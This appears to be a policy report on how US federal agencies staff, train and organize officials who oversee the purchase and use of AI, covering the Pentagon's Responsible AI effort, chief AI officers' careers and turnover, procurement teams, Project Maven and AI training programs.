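Responsible AI is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The CDAO issues guidance, and the military services and defense agencies (called components) apply it to their own systems. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found problems with both staffing and coordination. A 2023 memo had authorized ten positions for the work, including an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three, a figure also reported in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The department had reported 378 uses of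 AI at that point, and officials thought the true number was higher. The department's components were supposed to review these uses, and the three staff had to support them.

The Responsible AI Working Council, the components' main forum for sharing problems, also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because CDAO staff were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they could have used help with problems they ran into during those months. The Air Force, for example, was setting up its own AI governance system and had trouble finding out what other components did. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

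GAO also surveyed ten components between June and August 2025, asking each about one AI use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. But four reported that no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and four had not identified operational risks. Seven expected to monitor their system's outputs continuously after deployment, and the other three did not know whether anyone would.

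The Air Force respondent also complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. A better-staffed CDAO could help by drafting documentation requirements for components to put in their solicitations.

Ten of at least 378 uses are too few to show how common these gaps are, and the components described their own systems. The survey also took place almost entirely while the council was not meeting, so the answers may be worse than they would be today. Still, they show that an oversight body can formally exist while the people running a system don't know whether anyone will monitor it.

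The department agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing needs, but GAO lists both recommendations as open. Progress could be slow, since an older GAO recommendation that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce was still open in September 2025. Without that definition, the department can't easily tell whether it already employs people who could fill the seven empty positions.

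### The CDAO's move and the 2026 AI strategy

The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this an effective demotion. Feinberg said he wanted to bring AI strategy, development and use under one official and to deliver AI faster.

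Supporters said the move would help the department get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office work much more quickly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the CDAO's predecessor, argued that taking an office away from the deputy secretary leads the military to believe the office's work is not a priority, whatever the intention.

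The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, is a precedent. It once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had reduced its influence. Congress later required its director to report directly to the secretary.

Both sides mostly discuss how fast the Pentagon can adopt AI. The main change for oversight is that if the CDAO objects to a system the research and engineering organization wants, the under secretary can overrule it before the deputy secretary hears of the objection.

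But direct access to the deputy secretary had not been enough to make the oversight work. In November 2024 the department's inspector general found that the CDAO was late with its AI policy and that other offices were unsure what it was responsible for. The council stopped meeting around the same time, months before the move, and started again the month of the move. The move therefore did not cause the lapse, though CDAO officials cited the restructuring that followed as a reason to leave positions empty.

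In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that prioritized speed and called for an "AI first" military on a wartime footing. He set new timelines and told the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. He also said Responsible AI should use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy does not abolish the earlier principles, but an official who wants another month of testing now has to justify a delay that conflicts with the secretary's stated priority.

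That official can still make a good argument from the 2022 plan, which justified Responsible AI partly on the grounds that troops adopt systems faster when they trust them. A targeting tool doesn't speed up work if analysts ignore it because it keeps mistaking trucks for missile launchers. To make this argument well, the official needs test results, and producing them takes staff.

### Staff, expertise and standing

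Losing staff directly reduced the test office's expertise, because the remaining officers had to cover areas their former colleagues knew better. This probably weakened their standing too, since a program manager can more easily dismiss a question from someone new to the subject. Some of the damage to standing came from rank rather than expertise, since even the department's best electronic warfare specialist would be a GS-15 and therefore junior to a two-star general.

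Before August 2025, the CDAO had the rank but lacked the staff to make full use of it. A charter would cost almost nothing and could keep the council meeting, but staff would still have to prepare the meetings, answer the components' questions and follow up on their problems.

Neither case shows the effect of staff numbers alone. The test office lost employees, contractors, senior executives and secure rooms in a short period, so nobody can tell how much difference each loss made. GAO did not measure harm from missed problems, and Defense News pointed out that the June report described a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

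A researcher could measure the harm by comparing the defects that troops later find in programs the office kept on its list with those in similar programs it dropped. Counting defects in the office's own reports would not be enough, because a lower number could mean either better weapons or fewer people looking for faults.

Past reports would still be a useful baseline, but the office has made them harder to find. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports on 30 July 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. That concern is plausible, since AI can quickly combine scattered details from thousands of pages. But the law requires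 an unclassified version that needs no special handling, and POGO has posted copies of the old reports, so removing the links inconveniences American researchers more than it hinders a foreign government.

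## Who has served as federal chief AI officers

In March 2024 OMB gave federal agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer, which left little time to recruit one. *From Policy to Practice* (Petrosyan and Akinwumi, 2024) is an early look at the appointments, written for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group that works against housing discrimination. It identifies 16 appointees and closely examines eight, at agencies whose work affects housing or lending.

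| Agency | Highest degree | Years in AI or technology (estimate) | Other post at the agency, current or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Master's, management and accounting | None listed | Chief financial officer |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Bachelor's, information systems | 17 | Supervisor in the financial technology office |
| Veterans Affairs | Bachelor's, social studies | 8 | Chief technology officer |
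| Agriculture | Master's, field not listed | 14 | Chief data officer |
| GSA | Doctorate, disaster management | 7 | Chief data scientist |
| Energy | Master's, public policy | 4 | Director for emerging technology |
| Treasury | Master's, data analytics | 5 | Chief data officer; CIO |
| Justice | Doctorate, computer science | 8 | None (new hire) |

The appointees had strong records in leadership, public service and modernizing government technology. But Petrosyan and Akinwumi found little sign that most had worked on AI itself, and limited evidence that they had experience with AI risk management, civil rights or legal compliance.

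This gap does not show up in years of experience. The seven officials with available data averaged nine years in technology jobs, the same as the average in the industry job postings the study used for comparison. But the officials' figure covers any technology job, so years spent replacing an old payroll system would count.

OMB's 2024 memo set a minimum rank for chief AI officers but required no particular degree or length of experience. An existing official who took on the role was supposed to have significant AI expertise, according to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025). Without a more specific test, each agency could decide what counted as significant expertise.

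### A benchmark without procurement

Petrosyan and Akinwumi wrote a benchmark job description to give agencies a clearer standard. They began with the duties in OMB's memo, then reviewed listings for senior government jobs and 14 industry postings for similar roles. Thirteen of the 14 postings listed a background in computational sciences as a qualification, and 11 required a master's degree or doctorate. The alliance also ran a week-long survey in February 2024, received 38 responses and held seven follow-up interviews.

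About 23 of the 38 responses (61%) came from people in consumer rights groups, and only about five came from government employees. The alliance had sent the survey to its own members and social media followers, so the results mostly show what advocates wanted. They still disagreed about experience, with 46% preferring more than ten years and 38% preferring four to six.

Interviewees disagreed in similar ways. One participant said, "You cannot put a lawyer in this role and expect results." Thomas Meier, the CIO at the Massachusetts state auditor's office, thought executive experience mattered more than any particular degree. Jake Akervik, a HUD official, wanted chief AI officers to have the power to reject tools whose risks outweighed their benefits, a kind of standing that qualifications cannot provide.

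The finished benchmark, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Chief AI Officer for Federal Agencies*, requires a master's degree or doctorate, at least five to ten years of relevant leadership, a deep understanding of AI, and expertise or training in protecting civil rights. Federal experience is preferred, but procurement experience is not among the required or preferred qualifications. Procurement appears only in a duty copied from OMB's memo, on controls against non-compliant AI.

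The omission is surprising because *From Policy to Practice* opens with the rapid growth of federal spending on AI contracts. The machine-learning engineer in the benefits office, who arrived too late to secure a right to a retest, could easily have met the benchmark's technical requirements.

The study's assessment of individual officials also has limits. Petrosyan and Akinwumi relied on press releases, agency biographies, news articles and LinkedIn, and none of the agencies they contacted gave them a job description. An official may have spent years testing models without mentioning it online. The study also did not measure how well anyone did the job.

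### Earlier careers

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger group. They searched 266 agencies for chief AI officers and found that 80 had publicly named one by 20 October 2024. Of these officers, 45 had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of them had held jobs focused on AI. Nineteen had doctorates, three of them in computer science. One officer told the researchers that even the Chief AI Officers Council, where agencies' officers meet, had too little knowledge of AI.

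Most of the 80 officers had substantial experience in areas such as IT, cybersecurity and data governance. Wang and colleagues considered this experience useful for getting things done in government, but did not report how many had procurement experience. CIOs should have some procurement experience, at least where IT contracts come to them for approval.

Two of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officers (CDAOs) are the clearest examples of officials with acquisition experience. Radha Plumb, who became CDAO in April 2024, had been a deputy under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *The CAIOs Leading Responsible AI Development Across Government*. Cameron Stanley, who held the post in October 2026, once led Project Maven, whose early contracts suffered from unclear requirements.

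Only one of the 80 officers in 2024 came from outside government. He was Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton computer scientist appointed by the Justice Department. Several later appointees had recently worked in industry. Stanley had worked at Amazon Web Services, and Jeremy Walsh, the Food and Drug Administration's first chief AI officer, had spent 14 years at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

*From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) seems to point the other way, but it is weak evidence of a change in who gets the job. Denford, Dawson and Desouza report that 89% of the council's members under Trump had their previous job in government, compared with 19% under Biden. However, they classified Biden-era members by their last role before joining and Trump-era members by their current role, which makes the Trump-era members look more likely to have come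 from government. The groups were also small, with 17 and nine members, and included secretaries of state as well as technology officials.

### Holding two posts at once

Of the 80 officers in 2024, 71 (89%) also held another post. The practice continued after the change of administration. FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified 17 of the council's roughly two dozen agency officers in 2025. Five were also CIOs, five had data leadership roles and three were chief technology officers.

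In July 2026, GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* reported that at least 11 of the 15 cabinet departments had overlap among their top technology jobs, though not always involving the chief AI officer. It also cited a survey in which 30% of federal chief data officers said they were also chief AI officers. Only 12% of the 189 people contacted responded, so the 30% is about seven people.

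Holding other posts leaves a chief AI officer less time for AI. Taka Ariga, who held three posts at the Office of Personnel Management, including chief AI officer, said that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not." Officers at larger agencies told Wang and colleagues that the volume of AI work, along with questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press, could strain someone with two jobs. An officer who can spend one day a week on AI has about 50 days a year for strategy, compliance reports, council meetings and disputed purchases.

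Staff could do some of this work, but few agencies planned to spend much on them. Wang and colleagues found that about two-thirds of agencies did not specifically request AI funding in their 2025 budgets. The rest, excluding the Pentagon, requested an average of $270,000 to support their chief AI officers, enough for perhaps one or two specialists.

A second post can also strengthen an officer's standing. A CIO already has staff, a budget and a say over IT contracts. HUD's first chief AI officer had no technology experience listed in the housing alliance's study, but was also the chief financial officer, whom program offices can't easily ignore when they need money. At the Treasury, Paras Malik was both chief AI officer and counselor to the secretary. A small agency may not have enough AI work to justify a full-time officer.

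Holding two posts is most troubling when the chief AI officer's other office is buying the AI. In October 2026, Commerce and Labor each had one person serving as both CIO and chief AI officer. If a CIO's staff want an agency-wide system that needs a waiver, the official who decides on the waiver is also responsible for delivering the system. Higher rank would not help, because the officer would have to object to their own project. Requiring a second official's consent to waivers would help most in these cases.

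### Vacancies and turnover

GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on 19 October 2026, covers 25 agencies, including two that belong to larger departments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the term that a September 2026 executive order directed agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence," so some of the officials now have the title chief SI officer.

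The roster lists the officer as unknown at six agencies: Energy, Homeland Security, HUD, Justice, the Social Security Administration and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Another seven had acting officers: Health and Human Services (HHS), NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management, State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. The outlet could therefore name a permanent officer at fewer than half of the 25 agencies.

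An agency whose chief AI officer is listed as unknown may still have one. At Homeland Security and HUD, the departing official had been both CIO and chief AI officer, and it was unclear whether the new CIO had taken on both jobs. Some of the other entries relied on LinkedIn profiles or older compliance plans, which may be out of date.

Outsiders have few ways to find out who an agency's chief AI officer is. The Biden administration published a list on AI.gov, but by 2025 it was no longer public. When FedScoop asked agencies for names that year, Justice and Interior declined to give them and four other agencies did not respond. In July 2026 the CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* listed the member agencies but named only the chair, Gregory Barbaccia. Program offices presumably know who their chief AI officer is, but a claimant's lawyer or a congressional aide may not, which makes it harder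 for a reviewer to benefit from outside attention.

Turnover has been high. Of the 18 agencies on both the mid-2024 and October 2026 rosters, only four (Agriculture, Education, GSA and Labor) had the same chief AI officer on both. The change of president in January 2025 probably accounts for much of this, since new administrations usually bring in some of their own people.

But officers kept leaving after that. HHS has had at least four acting chief AI officers since mid-2024, including Peter Bowman-Davis, who was a Yale undergraduate when the department chose him, according to a Politico report that FedScoop cited. The National Science Foundation's Thu Williams served for nine months. Antoine McCord held the job at Homeland Security for about 17 months, from March 2025 to August 2026.

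Those periods are short compared with the purchases the officers oversee. VA leaders told GAO that a contract can take two years to award, so an officer who stays for 17 months would not see such a contract through from the first statement of need to signature. A program manager who dislikes a condition can wait for the next officer, who may not know why the last one insisted on it. Acting officers have a further disadvantage because colleagues may expect a permanent replacement at any time, even though one can take a long time to arrive. Amy Ritualo had been acting chief AI officer at State for about 21 months by October 2026.

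Officers who stay longer have more chance to build a record. Christopher Alvares joined the Department of Agriculture as a data analyst in 2008, expanded an analytics office from five people to more than 20, and became chief AI officer in 2023.

### After the post

Brookings studied 27 former chief AI officers and concluded in October 2026 that the post mostly reinforces existing careers instead of redirecting them. Some recent moves fit that pattern. Eric Sidle, HUD's CIO and chief AI officer, left to become CIO at Interior. Brian Peltier, who led technology and AI at the Social Security Administration, moved to a senior IT job at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Barbaccia planned to return to the software company Palantir (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*).

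This pattern could weaken or strengthen an officer's standing. Officers who expect to stay in government technology may hesitate to offend executives who could later hire them, and those returning to industry may one day want to sell to the same program offices, within the limits of ethics rules. But someone with a secure career to go back to can more easily risk losing the post over an objection.

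It also suggests that AI oversight is not yet a career of its own. A CIO can cite a large system delivered on time when applying for the next CIO job, but having stopped a faulty purchase helps a chief AI officer less if the next job is running an IT department.

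## Spreading the skills across a team and training existing staff

Few officials know government buying, can judge an AI system and have the rank to object, so most agencies will need several people to meet the three requirements. In the benefits office, a contracting specialist could write the paragraph on retests, a data scientist could decide what the retests should measure, and a senior official could make the program office take both of them seriously. All three have to start before the solicitation goes out, and one of them has to be responsible for insisting on the retests.

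### The team that M-25-22 calls for

M-25-22 requires agencies to have procedures for convening a cross-functional team, a group from different offices that handles one purchase together. OMB's examples of members are officials with expertise in acquisition, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, confidentiality, civil rights, civil liberties, budgeting, data, law and program evaluation, and agencies may add others. The examples do not include AI engineers, testers or the people who will use the system. A benefits office that copied the list could have nobody to design a test of the claims model and no examiner to say which claims are hard.

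The team starts work when the agency defines its requirements. It should help list the initial risks, and it must identify any risks to the nine principles for government AI, such as accuracy, security and traceability, set out in a 2020 executive order. OMB wants the time spent to match the complexity and risk of the purchase. This is sensible because if eight people each spent ten hours on every purchase, 50 purchases a year would take 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs.

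OMB sets no dates for later meetings. GSA's *Organizing and managing AI*, a chapter of its AI guide for agencies, recommends that a project's staff meet with legal, security and acquisition officials at the start, in the middle of planning and right before the solicitation. All of these meetings come before award, so a team that dissolved after the last one would not be there to read the first test results or advise on an extension. An agency could add one meeting before the system goes live and another about four months before the contract expires, to leave time for a retest.

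The memo also doesn't specify who writes up the team's findings or who decides when its members disagree. Agencies must include the team in "coordination and decision-making," but the memo gives it no vote or veto, and officials keep the authority they already had, so who decides depends on the subject. The program office says what it needs, the contracting officer controls what goes into the contract, and the chief AI officer rules on pilots and waivers. It is unclear who decides if, for example, the data scientist wants quarterly retests at $60,000 a year and the program office does not want to pay for them.

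Agencies can specify who writes up the team's findings and who resolves disagreements in their own procedures, which OMB told them to update by 29 December 2025. The contracting officer's staff could write up the findings, since they already keep the contract file. If the team can't agree, an executive above both the program office and the objector could decide in writing and attach the objection to the decision.

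### When nobody owns the objection

Suppose the benefits office's team has nine members. At the first meeting, the privacy lawyer points out that the vendor's standard license lets it keep claims files for two years. The contracting specialist assumes the lawyer will draft a replacement term, the lawyer assumes the specialist will negotiate one, and the security official considers it a privacy matter, so no one replaces the term. The minutes record that the team discussed data retention. The program office can later truthfully say that privacy and security officials took part in the purchase, but the vendor still keeps the files for two years. A single lawyer who insisted on changing the term would have served the office better than this team did.

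Adding members can make this worse, because each has more reason to think that a better-placed colleague will act. A simple remedy is to list every objection with one named owner, the exact wording the owner wants in the solicitation, and a deadline. The contracting officer would not publish the solicitation until the program office had accepted or rejected each change in writing. The owner of a serious objection should come from outside the program office and have a boss who will support them.

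### Three ways to organize the experts

An agency also has to decide where its experts sit between purchases.

| Design | What it does well | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Team formed for each purchase | Brings in people who know the program and its data | Members have other jobs, and the team dissolves at award |
| Central pool lent to program offices | Experts see many purchases and do not work for the program office | Program offices ask late or not at all, and the experts leave before the results come in |
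| Specialists placed in contracting offices | They see every purchase that reaches the office and can help change the contract text | Requests often arrive after the program office has settled on a product, and one specialist cannot know every kind of AI |

GSA's guide calls a central pool of AI staff "perhaps the most common pitfall to avoid." GSA reasons that borrowed data scientists are not accountable to the office that has to make the system work. It recommends placing AI staff inside program offices, where they report to program leaders, while a central group supplies computing tools and access to legal, security and acquisition help.

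That is a good argument about building AI, because an engineer who leaves after two months does not have to deal with the results. But it is a poor guide to oversight, because an engineer is badly placed to tell a program manager that the model has failed if that manager writes the engineer's appraisal. An agency that follows GSA's advice still needs at least one expert who reports to someone else.

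A central pool offers that independence, but its members usually only advise. If the program office ignores the advice, the expert moves on to the next request and the objection lapses. Pools can also supply acquisition expertise. Dimaapi's *Upskilling the Workforce on Digital Information Technology Acquisition* describes the "Procuremenati," a small group of buying experts at the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team, who helped agencies design contracts for digital services.

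Specialists in a contracting office are best placed to take responsibility for an objection before award, because they work beside the official who has to sign the contract. They are less useful after award if the office moves on to its next purchase. The office may also be under pressure to award quickly, and colleagues can then come to see the specialist as a nuisance.

Nobody appears to have compared these designs by the quality of the contracts they produce, so agencies have to choose by reasoning like this. A combination looks strongest for a large agency. A specialist in the contracting office would screen every technology purchase for AI. If a purchase was likely to be high-impact, an expert from a central pool would automatically join the team and stay assigned to the system until the contract ended. A small agency that buys two AI systems a year could share both the specialist and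 the expert with another agency.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone video with AI. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now runs it and uses machine learning and computer vision to pick out potential targets in imagery for people to assess. In GAO's review of 13 purchases, Maven officials gave the fullest account of how a program learned to buy AI.

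The Pentagon wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible, so it first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements. The program used Agile development, in which a vendor delivers small pieces of software often and adjusts the next piece based on user feedback. That method requires a customer who can reject poor work each week. Because the early contracts did not define acceptable work, officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.

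Before each award, officials also had to decide how much of the vendor's intellectual property and data the government needed to license so that other companies could compete for later work. Licensing too little could make the program dependent on one vendor, while demanding too much could mean paying for rights it never used or driving companies away. Maven officials knew that vendors could leave because Google, after employee protests, had announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract.

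The program held a two-day summit on data rights, where legal, program and contracting staff discussed the issues and suitable contract language. Officials still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses for AI contracts afterward, but later contract actions contained more specific terms on data ownership and data rights.

Maven then built a network of cross-functional teams to advise on its main decisions throughout the acquisition. The teams included computer scientists, software engineers, test officials, cybersecurity experts and product managers, so they had the technical members that OMB's examples leave out. The program held weekly planning meetings and worked in 90-day cycles, which gave specialists many more chances to raise a problem than three meetings before a solicitation would.

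Officials also awarded relatively small contracts to several AI vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. This approach lets a reviewer with doubts ask for a trial instead of trying to block the purchase. The program pays for products it will not use, but if four $250,000 trials reduce the chance of wasting $20 million from 20% to 10%, they cost $1 million and save an average of $2 million.

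By the time of GAO's review, officials were adding metrics and model performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. They had also estimated the program's costs over time, including the cost of keeping the system running.

This history comes from the program's own officials, and GAO did not date most of the steps or report whether the later contracts produced better models. Maven also had years to learn and a military mission that attracted attention and money, advantages a benefits office cannot count on. Its teams existed to help the program succeed. They brought technical knowledge into purchasing decisions, but GAO's account does not show that anyone on them could have challenged the program's leaders.

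### The AI Training Act and GSA's courses

Congress had already ordered AI training for civilian buyers in the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), known as the AI Training Act. OMB must provide the training at least once a year to employees who manage programs, develop or test systems, handle contracts or logistics, or estimate costs. The act excludes the Defense Department, so it does not cover Maven's staff. It expires in October 2032. A House bill from June 2025, the *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*, would expand the training within the executive branch.

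The law requires courses to explain how AI works, how it can benefit the government, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. It does not require them to cover contract terms, evaluation factors or data rights, so a course could satisfy the law without teaching anyone how to buy AI. OMB must offer the training, but the law does not require employees to take it.

GSA and OMB went further than the law requires by including a track on acquisition, taught with George Washington University's law school. Princeton helped with a leadership and policy track, and Stanford with a technical one. More than 12,000 people had registered by late September 2024, 41% more than the year before, according to GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024). In a follow-up post that December, GSA reported that more than 14,000 people from nearly 200 organizations had registered in total for the 21 sessions.

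In Nextgov/FCW's *What federal buyers need to succeed with AI-enabled procurement*, Timothy Cooke, whose company sells AI procurement training, compared the September figure of 12,000 with an acquisition workforce of about 200,000. He saw little evidence that a significant part of that workforce was getting the training the act requires. By his count of 162,000 staff at Defense and 48,000 at civilian agencies, 12,000 is less than 6% of the workforce.

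The comparison could be off in either direction. Any government employee could register, so some of the 12,000 probably do no purchasing. But most of the 200,000 work for Defense, which the act does not cover. If all 14,000 final registrants had been civilian acquisition staff, they would have made up 29% of the 48,000. The true share was probably well below that, and people who register do not always attend.

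No later total appears to be public, although the training continues. GSA planned to let agencies load the recorded sessions into their own learning systems, and it has since offered a free series on AI agents, *Mastering Agentic AI Systems*.

### DITAP

The Digital IT Acquisition Professional program (DITAP) is much more demanding. The U.S. Digital Service and OMB's procurement policy office developed it to teach contracting staff to buy software and other digital services, and the first class began in October 2015. Civilian contracting staff must take it if they mainly handle digital purchases above a set value, which was $7 million when OMB introduced the rule, according to Washington Technology's *White House official touts digital training programs*.

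The Federal Acquisition Institute's *CFCN 001 Digital Services Credential (DITAP)* (2026) lists an expected time of 80 hours over six months, but participants may need far more. Management Concepts, one of the companies that teach the course, advises participants in its *Digital IT Acquisition Professional (DITAP) Program Training Guide* (2026) to set aside about 12 hours a week, which comes to more than 200 hours over its 18 weeks of classes. Another provider, ICF (2025), charged $6,500 per person after a discount.

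Time and money help explain why the program has grown slowly. The U.S. Digital Service's *Transforming Federal IT Procurement through Digital IT Acquisition Training* reports that 54 people had completed the course when a 2016 survey of 24 agencies suggested that 6,500 acquisition staff might need digital training. By April 2023 the program had trained more than 1,000. Each class takes at most 30 people, so training the other 5,500 or so would take more than 180 full classes.

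The entry rules also keep out many of the people who review AI. U.S. Digital Service's *Digital IT Acquisition Professional Training Program (DITAP)* limits enrollment to people who hold a federal certification in contracting, program management or contract oversight and have at least two years of federal contracting experience. The benefits office's machine-learning engineer, who most needed to learn when a solicitation closes, could not enroll, and neither could most new recruits. Robles (2026), in *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*, reported in November that GSA's central buying arm wants to hire 1,000 people, many at entry level. The entry-level hires will have to learn the basics some other way for two years.

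DITAP also teaches little about AI. Four of the nearly 60 learning objectives in the Management Concepts guide mention it. In one, participants describe current AI tools and explain policy issues such as transparency and bias, and in another they consider how AI might affect a solicitation. Nothing in the list covers false alarms, test data or new model versions. The Federal Acquisition Institute's *Federal Credentials* lists five credentials, and the only one with AI in its title is for prompt engineering, the skill of writing instructions for AI models. That skill may help a contracting officer use AI, but it will not help the officer judge a vendor's accuracy figure.

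Contracting staff now have slightly less reason to take extra courses. The Federal Acquisition Institute announced that OMB's procurement policy office had cut their continuing education requirement from 100 points every two years to 80, which staff can earn from DITAP alone.

### Whether training changes what agencies buy

No public evaluation appears to show whether any of these courses changed a purchasing decision. The AI Training Act requires OMB to measure participation and collect feedback, but not to find out what participants did afterward. GSA reported 92% satisfaction with its 2024 series, but someone who is satisfied with a lecture on data rights may still sign the vendor's standard license.

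The Federal Acquisition Institute could run a better evaluation fairly cheaply by allocating seats in its free DITAP classes by lottery. It sponsors these classes occasionally, and the U.S. Digital Service says they usually fill within 30 minutes, so the institute could compare applicants who won seats with those who did not. A year later, reviewers who did not know who had taken the course could read solicitations from both groups and check whether they gave the agency a right to test, asked for error rates by type and limited what the vendor could do with government data. One class of 30 would be too small to detect anything but a large effect, so the institute would need to combine results from several classes.

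### Which skills need practice

A course can teach people what to check and how to check it in a simplified example. It can cover the stages of a purchase, the terms OMB requires and the arithmetic of false alarms. After an afternoon with the forgery tool's figures, most contracting officers could probably explain why "95% accurate" is not enough information.

Some skills are harder to teach, such as noticing a missing paragraph in a solicitation that looks complete, writing a requirement that a vendor cannot satisfy with documents alone, judging which objections are worth a week's delay, and responding to a vendor who insists that no other customer has asked for a retest. Reviewers improve at these by making decisions and seeing the results.

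DITAP tries to provide some of this. Participants work through a long case in which their early choices affect later outcomes, work as a group on a real agency's problem, and shadow a team that builds digital services for at least four hours. Dimaapi, who took the course while working as a contracting specialist at the Department of Education, also had to interview two influential people in the agency's acquisition hierarchy. The last module covers how to influence colleagues and when to stop pushing. This is the closest thing to training in standing, and it could help a reviewer frame an objection, but no course can provide rank or protection from reassignment.

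Four hours of shadowing is about 2% of the time participants should expect to spend. An agency could provide more practice by having staff from different professions work on the same live purchase. A data scientist could sit in while the evaluation team scores offers, and a contracting officer could calculate the error rates from a vendor's test before a specialist checks them. Agencies could also use old purchases as exercises, provided someone recorded what happened. For example, trainees could read the solicitation for FEMA's damage-assessment tool, list what was missing, and then learn which omissions caused trouble.

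### Lessons that agencies did not record

GAO found that Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and VA did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. As of September 2025, none of their department-wide policies required it, though some described it as useful. Officials at the agencies GAO studied said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI, and would have liked both lessons from other buyers and contract terms that an agency had already vetted.

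An agency can lose what it learns from an AI purchase if staff don't write it down. VA learned that SoKAT, a tool for finding signs of suicidal thinking that it retired in January 2023, was not enough of an improvement to justify its cost. That was useful to know because VA has several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention, but officials told GAO that they had not documented the lessons, which GAO considered a missed opportunity. A team buying the next tool would want to know which existing tools SoKAT had to beat, how far it fell short, whose survey responses it was tested on, and how much it cost. With those figures, the team could ask vendors to beat a known score before it spends anything on development.

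Some lessons carry over from one purchase to the next because the same people stay involved. GSA officials, for example, reused contract terms from earlier AI purchases for USAi. An agency loses this knowledge when those people leave.

M-25-22 gave GSA until 20 October 2025 to develop an online repository where agencies can share tools, contract clauses and negotiated prices. Only executive branch agencies can use it, which should make officials more willing to describe failures. Program offices still have little reason to publicize a bad purchase, so the contracting officer could require a one-page record before closing the file. It would list the terms the vendor accepted or refused, the price, the test results and a contact. OMB's rule protects sharing only within the agency, so a buyer may need permission to share test results more widely and should secure it before signing the contract.

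GAO recommended in April 2026 that all four agencies require officials to collect lessons and submit them to the repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO lists all four recommendations as open, but it changes a status only after confirming what an agency has done, so Homeland Security may have met its deadline. The Pentagon has been slow with a similar task. Its 2022 plan for responsible AI called for a toolkit of standard solicitation language, evaluation criteria and contract clauses, which the department was still developing in September 2025.

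## How agencies can recruit AI oversight officials

Training takes time, and an agency may have nobody suitable to train, so many agencies will have to recruit. Few applicants have both worked in government procurement and tested AI systems, so the agency has to choose which skill to hire for and which to teach. Most of the official's standing will have to come from the agency.

### What to hire for and what to teach

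Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Mahmood (2026) argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that agencies need technologists with AI expertise who know which systems to buy and how to fit them into existing ones. Mahmood would loosen the procurement rules, for example by letting more agencies use other transaction agreements, but says little about training these technologists in procurement. A technologist who didn't know which protections to ask for could do more damage under those agreements than under the normal rules.

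A technologist could learn the order of the decisions in a purchase within a week or two. Learning what vendors will accept takes several purchases, and a single award can take two years. Working alongside a contracting officer, the technologist could probably be useful within a few months, but might need two or three years before being able to work alone.

Will Roberts, who led acquisition at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told a Senate committee in 2023 that the government should focus its hiring and training on people who can buy AI well, because it mostly buys AI rather than makes it (*Written Testimony of Will Roberts*). Roberts wanted mandatory training for the whole acquisition workforce in the technology, the market and AI contract terms. By then Roberts worked for a company that sells acquisition services to agencies and could benefit from the proposal. But Roberts's own experience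 supports it, since Roberts was an Air Force contracting specialist who had been wary of new technology and learned about AI on the job in about three years.

Most contracting specialists could gain broad technical literacy after some months of reading real test reports. Learning to design a sound test, or to notice that a model predicts the wrong thing, could take years. People who have tested weapons or medical devices would have less to learn because they already know how to design a fair test and defend an unwelcome result.

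Andrea Brandon, who oversees budget and acquisition at the Interior Department, puts more weight on people who know the agency's work. In an interview for *In the Age of AI, Agencies Need to Train in Mission* (Host, 2026), Brandon complained that agencies direct AI training and money to technology executives who believe they can choose the systems alone. Brandon wants doctors, researchers, budget staff and contracting staff on the project team. Two British officials took a similar view in *Civil servants need AI confidence, not just coding skills* (Horton, 2026). Claudia Lundie of the Home Office wanted leaders to become "effective owners" of AI systems without becoming technical experts, and Gemma Elsworth of the Department for Work and Pensions wanted broad awareness for all staff and deeper knowledge in specialist teams.

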